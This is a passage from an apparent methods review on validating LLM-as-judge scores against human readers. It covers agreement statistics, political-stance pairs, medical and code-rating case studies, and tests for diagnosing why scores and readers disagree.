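Han reports no agreement coefficient, saying that the 20 cases do not share one simple set of labels. That is a good reason to leave out cases with entries such as "shared withdrawal", which is neither a yes nor a no. But both readers gave a plain yes or no on 14 cases, the eight anchors and the six boundary disagreements.

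| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| First reader: no | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Han does not report the following figures, which are calculated from Han's published table. The readers agree on 8 of 14 cases, or 57 percent. The agreement expected by chance is 11/14 × 7/14 + 3/14 × 7/14 = 0.5, or 7 cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.571 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.14.

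With only 14 cases, the figure is very uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval of about −0.4 to 0.7. AC1 for the same cases is also low, at about 0.21, so the figure isn't low merely because yes was the more common verdict.

The readers may have disagreed partly because the first was readier to say yes. With 11 yeses from the first reader and seven from the second, they could have agreed on at most ten cases, which would give a kappa of 0.43. In five of the six disagreements, the first reader said yes and the second said no. But six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence. Selecting hard cases may also have lowered the observed kappa, and the kappa for all of Han's pairs could be much higher.

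Still, given the low figure, having eight anchors does not show that people can reliably recognise a difference in stance. An anchor is by definition a case on which the readers agree, and luck could have produced nearly as many. The texts are better evidence, because anybody can check details such as the invented anger and raised voice in case 1. The readers' confidence adds a little support, since they agreed on four of the five cases about which both were highly confident and on four of the other nine.

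The two readers agreed less often on the structural prompts. The first reader found a difference in all four structural cases, but the second confirmed only one. On the surface prompts, they agreed on six of nine. Han's feature rubric gave the structural view of gpt-5.1's answers a much higher mean than the surface view. These readings offer little support for taking that mean at face value, but four cases are too few to refute it.

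### Convergence and withdrawal

For the six mismatches, the important observation is not how far apart two answers are. Han describes three main patterns:

- Convergence: prompts that invite opposite positions draw the same stance.
- Shared withdrawal: both answers stop supporting the position that their prompt puts forward.
- Selective withdrawal: one answer withdraws its support and the other does not.

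In case 9, both prompts state that women are underrepresented and have to meet a higher standard in evaluations. Asked whether people should defend hiring policies that seek more women, the model answers yes. Asked whether excluded men should describe such a policy as reverse discrimination, it answers no. These opposite answers express the same stance, because both treat the policy as correcting an existing disadvantage.

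Convergence need not be a fault, because the two prompts contain the same evidence and a person who accepted it could consistently give both answers. Case 20 covers the same hiring family with evidence against the claimed disadvantage, and there the first reader recorded selective withdrawal. If the model had simply followed the evidence, its support for the policy should have weakened and its view of the complaint should have softened together. Only one answer seems to have changed, which is a reason to look more closely and would not be visible from scoring case 9 alone.

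Case 12 is about the women-only space again, but with counter-evidence in the prompts. The first reader recorded "shared withdrawal" and the second wrote "difficult, but symmetric". A difference score of zero would be correct because the answers are symmetric, but the score would also be zero if both answers had defended their sides equally well.

Suppose, for example, that a judge scores each answer from −2 (against a policy) to +2 (for it), and gives 0 to an answer that takes no position. There are two questions, one inviting a defence of the policy and the other a complaint about it.

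| Pattern | Answer to the defence question | Answer to the complaint question | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer supports its own side | +2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Each answer mildly supports its own side | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both answers take a balanced position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convergence in favour of the policy | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Convergence against the policy | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
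| Shared withdrawal | 0 (no position) | 0 (no position) | 0 | 0 |
| Selective withdrawal | +2 | 0 (no position) | 2 | +1 |

Four different patterns produce a difference of zero. Reporting the average as well would reveal both kinds of convergence, but not shared withdrawal, which has the same difference and average as two balanced answers. To tell these two apart, the judge has to record whether each answer takes a position. Adding more pairs won't help, because the mean difference leaves out the same information.

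Changing the scale doesn't solve the problem either. If the judge instead rated how far each answer supports the claim in its own question, two answers that both favoured the policy would score +2 and −2. The difference would be 4, and someone who saw only that number could conclude that the model had taken two opposing positions.

Published evaluations have the same limitation. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write for and against positions on 14 political topics in 16 languages. An LLM judge then marked each of 12,318 pairs A if the model had helped the favourable side more, B if it had helped the opposing side more, and C for "symmetric help or symmetric decline". A pair of good essays and a pair of refusals both get a C. This overlap can't have mattered much here, because the researchers checked for refusals separately and confirmed only 790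 among about 74,000 passages. Even if all 790 were paired with each other in the graded set, they would make up only about 3 percent of the pairs.

Refusals could matter more in other data. A comparison in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists even-handedness scores of 90 percent for GPT-5.5 and 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.5 declined to help in 1 percent of cases and Gemini in 8 percent. Reporting refusals separately, as that paper does, shows this difference, which the scores alone do not. Anthropic also rates its paired political prompts on several criteria, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* has one scale for unbalanced coverage and another for unjustified refusals.

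Averages across users can hide the same patterns. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political view and then asked a question. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses everybody, one that gives everybody the same balanced answer, and one that agrees with each user could all average 5 on a 0-to-10 scale for abortion. Timoneda therefore analysed refusals separately and left them out of the stance scores. Answers that set out both sides without endorsing either also counted as refusals.

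The results included an example of each kind of withdrawal. Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers on abortion. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually refused, but when it did answer, its average position ranged from 0.09 for strongly conservative users to 8.21 for users at the other end of the political spectrum. Scoring its refusals as 5 made it look moderate. Timoneda compared users and Han compared prompts, but in both cases a reader can see the pattern only by comparing several answers and noting which ones take a position.

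Judges can also disagree about whether an answer has declined the task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check on the usual Claude graders. The graders differed most on Llama 4's answers, and staff read some of the pairs of answers to find out why. GPT-5 had sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user asked, while Claude had graded those pairs as uneven. GPT-5 also tolerated larger differences in how persuasive two helpful answers were. The graders had the same instructions but seem to have weighed parts of them differently, so the written definition should say whether a polite answer with no substance counts as help.

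Reading items together also helps outside politics. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed automatically written explanations of features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. One feature responded to words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only to "state". An expert who looked at both noticed that the first seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which is an arbitrary way to divide the words. Each explanation was faithful to its feature, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

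### Can "mismatch" excuse any disagreement?

A sceptic could object that the mismatch class is too convenient. Whenever two readers disagree, or a reader disagrees with a score, the reviewer can say the two assessments were of different things. Neither assessment then has to be wrong, and no result could count against the review.

Case 3, the conditional version of the emotional-control pair, shows that the worry is reasonable. The first reader answered no and treated the case as a check on how the conditions were designed. The second answered yes, with high confidence. Han groups this apparent disagreement with the mismatches because the readers were asking different questions about the case.

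Under a stricter rule, a case would count as a mismatch only if the second reader independently names the same pattern. The table shows this rule applied to Han's six cases.

| Case | First reader | Second reader | Same pattern named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No; the pair collapses | Difficult, but clear one-sided convergence | Yes |
| 12 | No; shared withdrawal | Difficult, but symmetric | Partly |
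| 14 and 15 | No; shared withdrawal | Difficult, same type as case 12 | Partly |
| 20 | No; selective withdrawal | Difficult; the answers behave very differently | Partly |
| 3 | No; a check on the conditions | Yes, high confidence | No |

Only case 9 clearly passes, because the second reader noticed without help that the answers to opposite prompts had been pulled toward the same stance. In case 12 the second reader recorded symmetry but not withdrawal, and two answers can be symmetric without withdrawal. Han's summary nevertheless credits both readers with seeing withdrawal. Cases 14 and 15 depend on the reading of case 12, so the three are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

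Case 3 fails and belongs with the boundary disagreements. Moving it there changes the class sizes from 8, 6 and 6 to 8, 7 and 5. It also raises the number of cases with two plain verdicts from 14 to 15, which lowers kappa from 0.14 to about 0.04. This drop illustrates the sceptic's concern that filing awkward disagreements as mismatches makes the readers look more consistent.

However, the strict rule ignores that the second reader called all five of the other cases difficult, and used that word for none of the remaining 15. The second reader had not seen the first reader's conclusions but singled out the same cases as a poor fit for a yes-or-no question. This is decent evidence that the five cases are of a different kind, even where the second reader did not say what kind.

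The second reading would be weaker evidence if the second reader had seen the case names in the published record, where case 9 is under "convergence" and case 12 is under "withdrawal". Han states that the second reader was blind to the first pass, so the names were presumably added later or hidden, but using neutral case numbers would remove the doubt.

A reviewer can make the strict rule easier to apply by asking readers an open question, such as "What do these two answers do?", before the yes-or-no one. The readers can then describe convergence or withdrawal in their own words. Showing them a list of patterns first would produce more matches, but readers would report some of those only because the list suggested them.

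### Han's list of judge failures

From the case review and the comparison of readouts, Han compiled five ways in which the automated scoring went wrong:

- False symmetry: readers can see a difference, but the score is low or zero.
- Missed justification: the judge treats a rich defence of a policy as neutral explanation.
- Ignored conditions: an answer distorts or disregards the conditions in its prompt, and the main score does not change.
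- Score-object mismatch: the score summarizes something other than what readers use to interpret the text.
- Template answers: a smaller model recites a familiar account of social roles instead of reasoning from the roles in the prompt, and the judge counts the result as a difference in stance.

The first two assume that the reader is right and the judge is wrong, so only anchor cases can support them. A judge that treated the defence of the women-only space in case 10 as neutral might agree with the second reader. Case 13, the scholarship pair, would be a better test. In Han's rerun on contested topics, the direct comparison of pairs gave gpt-5.1's surface answers a mean of exactly 0.0. If the scholarship pair was in that rerun and scores cannot be negative, the judge gave it a zero even though both readers were highly confident of a difference.

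Ignored conditions and template answers begin as mistakes by the model that wrote the text. A reader can find them by checking each answer against its prompt. This takes much less interpretation than judging stance, and two readers should agree more often.

The published record of the 20 cases omits the automated scores. It shows where the two readers agreed with each other but not how often any of the three readouts agreed with them, so there is no rate for any of the five failures, even within these 20 cases. Including each readout's scores after both readers had finished would have added at most 60 numbers.

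## Finding out why the score and the readers differ

Once the readers have finished, the reviewer can compare their verdicts with the automated scores. Some scores will contradict both readers' verdicts. Rereading those cases usually suggests a reason, but that isn't enough, because people can find a plausible reason for almost any disagreement afterwards. The "mismatch" label in Han's review raised the same worry.

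A better check is to change only the suspected cause and judge the cases again. For example, if a judge seems to have gone wrong because it wasn't given the user's question, the reviewer can add the question. The new scores should then match the readers' judgments on the disputed cases and mostly stay the same on cases where the two already agreed. If the scores change as often on the agreed cases as on the disputed ones, the explanation is probably wrong.

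### Different thresholds and time windows

*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the clinical notes of 108 patients taking trofinetide for Rett syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development. Trofinetide is the first approved treatment for the disorder and often causes diarrhea. Claude Opus 4.6 read each relevant note under two different prompts, and a note counted as positive only if both answers were yes. A program then marked a patient positive for a six-month window if any note in that window was positive.

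Two nurses and two neurologists reviewed 56 of the patients and agreed on a label for each of 183 patient-windows. The automated result matched 154 of these labels, or 84.2 percent. It missed diarrhea in 17 of the other 29 and wrongly reported it in 12. Palacios and colleagues give three causes for the 29 discrepancies:

- Different severity thresholds (14): the notes mention diarrhea, but the clinicians and the model differed about whether it was serious enough to count.
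- Adjacent time window (12): a supporting note exists, but it falls in the window before or after the one the clinicians had in mind.
- No evidence (3): the clinicians recorded diarrhea that none of the notes selected for that window mentioned.

Counting the 14 threshold cases as correct would raise the match to 168 of 183, or 91.8 percent. Palacios and colleagues call this figure a bound, not a corrected accuracy. It assumes that all 14 labels would match the model's under a shared threshold, but nobody has relabelled those cases. A shared threshold could also change some of the 154 labels that now match, which the calculation doesn't account for. Counting the 12 window cases as correct too would bring the figure to 98.4 percent without any change in the model's output.

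The proper test is to write one threshold into both the prompt and the readers' instructions, then have the model and the readers judge all the cases again. The clinicians already had a four-level severity scale, running from loose stool in the diaper to watery stool outside the clothes. They could have agreed, for instance, to count only level 2 and above. If the threshold was the cause, most of the 14 disputes would disappear and few new ones would arise.

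Palacios and colleagues ran the model's half of this test by changing the prompt's definition of diarrhea. The match was 75.2 percent when the prompt counted any current diarrhea, 79.6 percent when it excluded mild or controlled diarrhea, and 84.2 percent when it also required concern or a change in treatment. The last change cut the false alarms from 21 to 12 and lost only one correct detection. This suggests severity matters, but the evidence is weak. The researchers picked the best of five prompts using the same 183 cases on which they reported its performance, and its lead over the 79.6 percent prompt was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.15).

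When the time windows are wrong, a miss in one window often comes with a false alarm in a neighbouring one. Correcting the dates with records independent of the readers' labels tests for this. In one example, the windows originally started from the date in the hospital's order table, but families often began treatment much later. One patient's first recorded dose came 114 days after the order. Using evidence of the first dose instead moved the median patient's start by 116 days, and the match rose from 77.1 to 79.6 percent with the same prompt.

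As a control, the researchers assigned start dates at random and shuffled the window labels. None of 200 draws matched the clinicians as well as the corrected dates did. However, the rerun with corrected dates also included newer notes, so the dates may not account for the whole gain.

Realigning the data to fit the labels is much less convincing. In another experiment, Palacios and colleagues shifted each patient's predictions so that the first positive one fell in the first window after treatment began. The match rose from 79.8 to 84.2 percent. But 35 of the 47 positive labels were in that window, so marking it positive and every other window negative would have scored 82.5 percent without using the notes at all. They use the shift only to locate the errors.

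Their list of causes also omits misread notes. A rule assigned each of the 29 cases to a cause by where the supporting notes fell, and nobody reread the notes. The model probably did misread some. When the clinicians checked 102 of its calls on 17 other symptoms, they disagreed with ten, mainly because the model had treated a past symptom as a current one. Twenty-nine patient-windows are few enough for a clinician to reread, which would show whether the same mistake affected the diarrhea results.

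### Missing context and readers' mistakes

In the three Rett cases without evidence, the clinicians may have known about phone calls or messages that weren't in the model's input. A reviewer can test this by adding those records to the input. If the model still misses the diarrhea, the lack of context wasn't the only cause.

Converting a test from one format to another can also remove context. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned some multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the answer options. Medical experts and LLM judges then decided whether models' answers were correct. A senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one expert contradicted seven LLM judges that all agreed.

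In three of the 74 cases, the answer key was wrong because the official answer was out of date. The physician coded the other 71 by pattern, sometimes assigning more than one pattern to a case. The last column leaves out one expert whose judgments on control items differed from everyone else's.

| Pattern in the answer | Cases | Expert accepted the answer | Cases without the excluded expert |
|---|---|---|---|
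| Valid answer to another interpretation of the question | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| Error in content that the question did not ask for | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Medical term that does not exist | 14 | 2 | 11 |
| Less detail than the official answer | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Real medical term misspelled | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Real medical term misused | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The judges accepted all 14 answers that the expert had rejected for an error in extra content, and they rejected 19 of the 20 that the expert had accepted as valid alternatives. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly checked for overlap with the answer key.

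Most of the valid alternatives arose because the questions no longer included their answer options. Three questions, for example, asked which statement was false. Without a list to choose from, the models wrote their own false statements, which answered the questions as worded but did not match the answer key.

Showing the original options to the experts and the judges would test this explanation. The experts could then see which answer was expected, so more of them should agree with the judges. That would explain the disagreement, but the score would still be unfair because the models had to answer without the options.

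The other patterns need different tests. If an expert rejected an answer because of an error in an unnecessary sentence, deleting that sentence should change the verdict. If the problem was an invented term, replacing it with the correct one should change the verdict. Lasik and colleagues did not run these tests, and many answers had other defects too, so their counts show which features accompany disagreement but not whether any one of them caused it.

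Lasik and colleagues' physician also coded only disputed cases. If answers that everyone judged alike contained just as many invented terms, those terms would explain little of the disagreement. A reviewer can check this by mixing in some undisputed cases and hiding all the verdicts from the coder. The physician could see the expert's verdict and any comments, which may have suggested a pattern.

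A single reader can change which pattern is most common. The excluded expert supplied 28 of the 71 cases, including 13 of the 20 valid alternatives. Valid alternatives are the most common pattern when those 28 cases are included, but errors in extra content are twice as common as valid alternatives when they are left out. The 15 control items that each expert judged revealed the problem.

Still, an unusual reader is not always wrong. The physician found only one possible misunderstanding of the question among the 20 cases, so at least 12 of the excluded expert's 13 cases had an answer that was valid for the question as worded. To check whether a particular verdict was a mistake, the reviewer can have someone reread the case without seeing the score or the earlier verdict.

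The rereading should also include cases where the reader and the score agreed. Suppose a reader's yes-or-no verdicts match the score on 80 of 100 cases, and the reader made five mistakes among the 20 disagreements and five among the 80 matches. Correcting only the mistakes among the disagreements would raise the number of matches to 85. Correcting all ten mistakes would leave it at 80, because five of the original matches would become disagreements.

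### Wording in place of meaning

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gave five models 2,216 public statements, many of them misleading, with a short description of the context, and asked them to write what a reader would probably conclude from each one. Yi compared their answers with reference interpretations using two measures. The first, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The second is a grade for whether the answer keeps the central meaning of the reference.

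| Model | ROUGE-L | Fully equivalent in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.387 | 91% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.314 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.289 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.256 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.228 | 97% |

Claude Fable 5 ranks last by word overlap but first by meaning, probably because it expressed the same conclusions as the reference texts in different words. The reference texts may also have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, which extracted the evidence behind them. A model drafted the annotations before people checked them, and some of its phrasing may have remained.

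The equivalence grades have a weakness too, because Yi does not say who or what assigned them. If the grader was a lenient language model, the true shares could be lower and the models could rank differently. The results are good evidence that low word overlap need not mean a poor interpretation, but weaker evidence that Claude Fable 5 interpreted the statements best.

A reviewer can test whether a score depends on wording by making two kinds of edit, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims. One rewords the text without changing its meaning, and the other changes the meaning by altering as few words as possible. A score that depends on wording will drop after the first kind of edit and hardly change after the second, as word overlap does in the earlier example of the committee's plan.

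Readability formulas also score the surface of a text. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade at which a student could read it:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "The test detects ARDS" has four words and five syllables, counting the abbreviation as one syllable, which gives a grade of 0.7. "The test detects ARDS, a very serious lung disease" has nine words and 14 syllables, which gives 6.3. The explanation helps anyone who doesn't know the abbreviation, but according to the formula it makes the sentence more than five grades harder.

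Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found a real summary with this problem. The summary explained ARDS in much the same way, and readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9, which is college level. The study used 60 summaries of ten scientific papers, including this one, to compare eight readability formulas and five language models with human ratings.

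Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular measure in the surveyed papers, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.16. The two best formulas, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, reached 0.37 and 0.36, and the five language models ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. The best model was significantly better than Flesch-Kincaid, but its lead over the two best formulas could have been due to chance. The models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

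Cachola and colleagues consider two explanations for the formulas' poor results and think both apply. The first is that most of the formulas come from education, where a readable text is one that suits a certain school grade. A plain-language summary is readable if an adult without expert knowledge can understand the research, so a formula could measure grade level accurately and still be a poor measure of these summaries. The second is that the formulas measure even grade level badly.

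Testing the formula on the job it was made for would help show whether it defines readability differently from the readers or measures it poorly. If it predicts which texts pupils in each grade understand but not how adults rate summaries, the definitions differ. If it fails at both, it is a poor measure under either definition. One result already points to poor measurement. Flesch-Kincaid ranked abstracts from arXiv, a repository of research papers, as the second most readable of ten collections, ahead of several written for the general public, while the best language model ranked the abstracts last.

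Researchers still use these formulas on text written by models. *Not too long do read* (2025) applied seven of them to very short summaries of scientific papers. All seven rated the models' summaries as harder to read than both the human-written summaries and the original abstracts. Readers might also find them harder, but the scores don't show whether they do, because a short summary may score as difficult simply for packing long technical words into long sentences.

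Rewording tests should keep the topic fixed, for example by comparing two versions of the same text about surgery. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) derives the formula's sensitivity to topic from a mathematical model of how texts are made. It also cites evidence that people's judgments of readability change with the topic. A difference in score between a text about surgery and one about gardening could therefore reflect a real difference in difficulty.

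### Scores with misleading names

A score called "coherence" can be compared with human ratings of other qualities as well as coherence. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses*. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them on several metrics, and human raters judged 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The table gives the rank correlations between the judge's metrics and the human criteria.

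| Judge's metric | Human accuracy | Human nuance | Human coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correctness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The judge's scores appear to be mislabeled. Its coherence score tracks human ratings of accuracy better than human ratings of coherence, and its correctness score tracks human ratings of coherence best.

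However, each correlation rests on only five data points, the average scores of the five models. For the judge's coherence score, neither the 0.63 nor the 0.36 is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.25 and 0.55). Leaving out Llama 4 Scout also reverses which correlation is larger. Recalculated from the published averages, the correlation with human coherence rises to 0.95, while the correlation with human accuracy rises only to 0.74.

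The data behind the averages are also limited. Four of the five models had average coherence scores between 4.994 and 5 on a five-point scale, so their order depends on a few thousandths of a point. The human averages are based on only 12 interpretations per model, and each model's 12 came from different excerpts, so some models may have had easier excerpts.

Judging by the individual scores, the judge's coherence metric seems to have worked mainly as a check for contradictions. The judge gave the highest possible score to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people rated. In its explanations, it usually called a response logically cohesive if it contained no contradiction or obvious error of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped in the middle of a sentence, but the judge gave it an average of 4.88 for coherence, while the human raters gave it 4.06.

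To test whether a score's name matches what it measures, a reviewer should correlate the score with every human criterion, using individual texts instead of model averages. If the name fits, the score should correlate more strongly with the criterion it is named after than with the others. Campbell and Fiske's comparison of traits and methods is based on the same reasoning. With sixty texts, each correlation would have a standard error of roughly 0.13, which is small enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.9, but not 0.36 from 0.63 with much confidence. When nearly every text gets the same score, as with coherence here, the reviewer first needs texts that vary more, including some that are plainly incoherent.

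Reading the cases where the score and the readers differ most can suggest what a metric responds to. A model interpreted the excerpt "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" as showing that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the automated judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the excerpt did not state the astonishment. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalizes reasonable inferences and rewards closeness to the literal text.

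Another of their examples fits this explanation less well. From "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model inferred that the speaker had extensive experience as an educator. The quoted words do not mention extensive experience, yet the judge gave the inference full marks for faithfulness, while people gave it 2.22. A reviewer could test the explanation by writing a literal and an inferential interpretation of each of 20 excerpts and keeping the pairs that readers consider equally accurate. If the judge consistently scored the literal versions higher, the explanation would be much better supported.

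### Choosing a test

A disagreement can have several causes at once. For instance, a judge may lack context and also use a stricter threshold than the readers, so it is best to make one change at a time. Blind rereading is a good first step because it can reveal disagreements that came from a reader's mistake and need no further explanation. If no test resolves a case, the reviewer should record its cause as unknown instead of choosing the closest label.

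| Cause | Sign in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different threshold | Disputes cluster around mild or borderline cases | Give the readers and the judge the same written threshold, then rejudge all the cases |
| Different unit or time window | A miss sits next to a false alarm in the neighbouring unit | Realign the units using independent records, and compare the result with random shifts |
| Missing context | Readers cite facts that the judge could not see, or several answers seem valid | Give the readers and the judge the same missing material |
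| Surface feature in place of meaning | The score follows length, shared words or syllables | Change the wording but not the meaning, then the meaning with few changes in wording |
| Misleading metric name | The score hardly varies, or follows a different human criterion | Correlate it with every human criterion across individual texts |
| Reader's mistake | One reader supplies many of the disputes or differs from the others on control cases | Have someone reread disputed and undisputed cases blind |

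## Comparing the score with readers who disagree

These tests compare the score with a verdict from the readers. When readers disagree, researchers usually treat the average or median of their ratings as the right answer. If three readers rate a summary 2, 3 and 5, the median is 3, and an automated score of 3 counts as exactly right even though two of the three readers gave a different rating.

A score's agreement with such a label is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do at the same task. A correlation of 0.6 is poor if another reader would reach 0.9, but excellent if that reader would reach only 0.5. METR's human-written patches provided this baseline for code. For ratings, individual readers' agreement with the label can serve as the baseline.

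### Putting a person in the judge's place

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) built human baselines for three existing sets of software engineering ratings. For each set, they selected the judge that had done best in the original study.

| Task | Items | Readers per item | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, which describe a change to software | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
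| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

Most studies compare the readers' agreement with one another to the judge's agreement with the median, both measured here by Krippendorff's alpha:

raw gap = α(readers with one another) − α(judge with the median of all readers)

A positive gap means that people are ahead. But the comparison favours the judge, because a median evens out the readers' individual quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than one person's rating. He and colleagues correct for this by holding out each reader in turn and comparing that reader with the median of the others:

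matched gap = α(each reader with the median of the others) − α(judge with the median of all readers)

They also calculate a gap that uses no median and treats the judge as one more reader:

pairwise gap = average α(two readers) − average α(judge and one reader)

The summary that readers rated 2, 3 and 5 shows how the three comparisons differ. The judge again gives it a 3. Alpha needs many items, so this example uses the distance between ratings instead. In the matched comparison, the reader who gave a 2 is compared with the median of 3 and 5, which is 4, so that reader is 2 points off.

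| Comparison | People's distances | Average | Judge's distances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched | 2, 0.5, 2.5 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 |

The judge is ahead in all three comparisons, but its lead in the pairwise comparison is only half its lead in the raw one. Matching makes little difference here because the median of two ratings is nearly as noisy as a single rating. According to He and colleagues, the matched baseline needs at least four readers to work properly.

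The choice of comparison changes the result for the six readers of the commit messages. On how well a message explains why the change was made, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the readers' median, while the readers had 0.69 with one another, so GPT-4 seemed better than a person. But a held-out reader had 0.78 with the median of the others. Across all nine combinations of task, criterion and programming language, the pairwise gap favoured people by between 0.04 and 0.31, and only the gap for readability could plausibly be due to chance.

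### Why judges look good on contested cases

An overall figure can hide the cases where a judge does well or badly. *Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore recommended grouping items by how much the readers agree and reporting each group separately. He and colleagues also do this with the "why" ratings of commit messages, calling a message contested if its highest and lowest ratings are at least two points apart. Half the messages, 200 in all, are contested. GPT-4's apparent lead over people on these messages depends on which comparison is used.

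| How the comparison is made | GPT-4's lead in alpha |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 as one more reader | 0.07 |
| Matched, with a held-out reader | 0.06 |
| One group of readers picks the contested messages, another rates them | 0.03 |
| The other five readers both pick the messages and supply the median | −0.04 |

Without the raw comparison, only the pairwise lead of 0.07 remains statistically significant. Most of the original lead came from measuring a judge's agreement against a median but people's agreement against individuals.

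The last two rows deal with a different problem, which matching can't fix. Suppose two readers answer yes or no, and a reviewer keeps only the cases on which they disagree. Their agreement on those cases is zero because that is how the reviewer picked them. A third person must side with one of them on each case, and so agrees with half of their verdicts. This makes the third person look much better than either reader, but answering at random would give the same result.

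For code summaries that all three readers scored differently on content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. Held-out readers had an alpha of about zero, so GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 in both languages. He et al. then put each reader in GPT-4-turbo's place as judge and let the other two decide which summaries were contested. That reader led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

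Even this comparison favors GPT-4-turbo, because the two results use different sets of contested summaries. When He and colleagues scored it on the same summaries as the person and against the same two readers, its lead was 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python, and a person in the same position did better in both languages. The original Java result also came from only 23 summaries.

Selecting easy cases has the opposite effect. If a reviewer keeps only the summaries on which all three readers agree, a held-out reader has a perfect alpha, so any judge that ever differs must look worse than a person. Some of that agreement will have been luck. When only the other five readers' agreement determined which commit messages were kept, the held-out reader's alpha fell from 1 to 0.93 for describing what had changed and to 0.76 for explaining why. GPT-4 was still significantly behind. On readability, the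 same correction cut Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement code from 0.27 to 0.13, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The readers who decide which cases are contested should not be the ones whose agreement serves as the baseline. With six readers, three can do each job. With three to five, a reviewer can still treat each reader in turn as the judge and let the others decide which cases are contested, as He and colleagues did. Two readers are too few for either method.

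### Newer judges

The original judges are old, so He and colleagues ran three newer models on the same items. They also tested two systems that combine several judgments. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury merges the results of different judging strategies. They ran both systems on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, to save money. The table gives each judge's alpha with the readers' median for five of the nine comparisons.

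| Judge | Content, Java | Content, Python | Commit: what | Commit: why | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reader | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Best original judge | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
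| SE-Jury | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

None of the newer judges beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. This is surprising, since the newer models are much more capable than GPT-4, but the test favored the original judge. The original studies chose their best judge after seeing its results on these ratings, and the newer models had to use the prompts that worked best for the older ones. Alpha, unlike a rank correlation, also falls when a judge is simply stricter than the readers. Stronger models have come out since, and they might do better with prompts written for them.

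The exception is readability, where CodeVisionary and SE-Jury both scored above the held-out reader, though the differences could be chance. CodeVisionary's lead became significant when the other eight readers formed the groups and supplied the median. However, there was little agreement to match, since the nine readers, all computer science students, had an alpha of only 0.23 with one another.

For studies that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It measures how close a judge's ratings are to those of individual readers, on a scale where 0 is a random scorer and 1 is the readers' closeness to one another. Each item has a weight, which is the distance between a random scorer and the readers minus the average distance between the readers themselves:

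score = Σ weight × (random distance − judge's distance) / Σ weight × (random distance − readers' distance)

Their example has three texts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the random scorer picks every score equally often.

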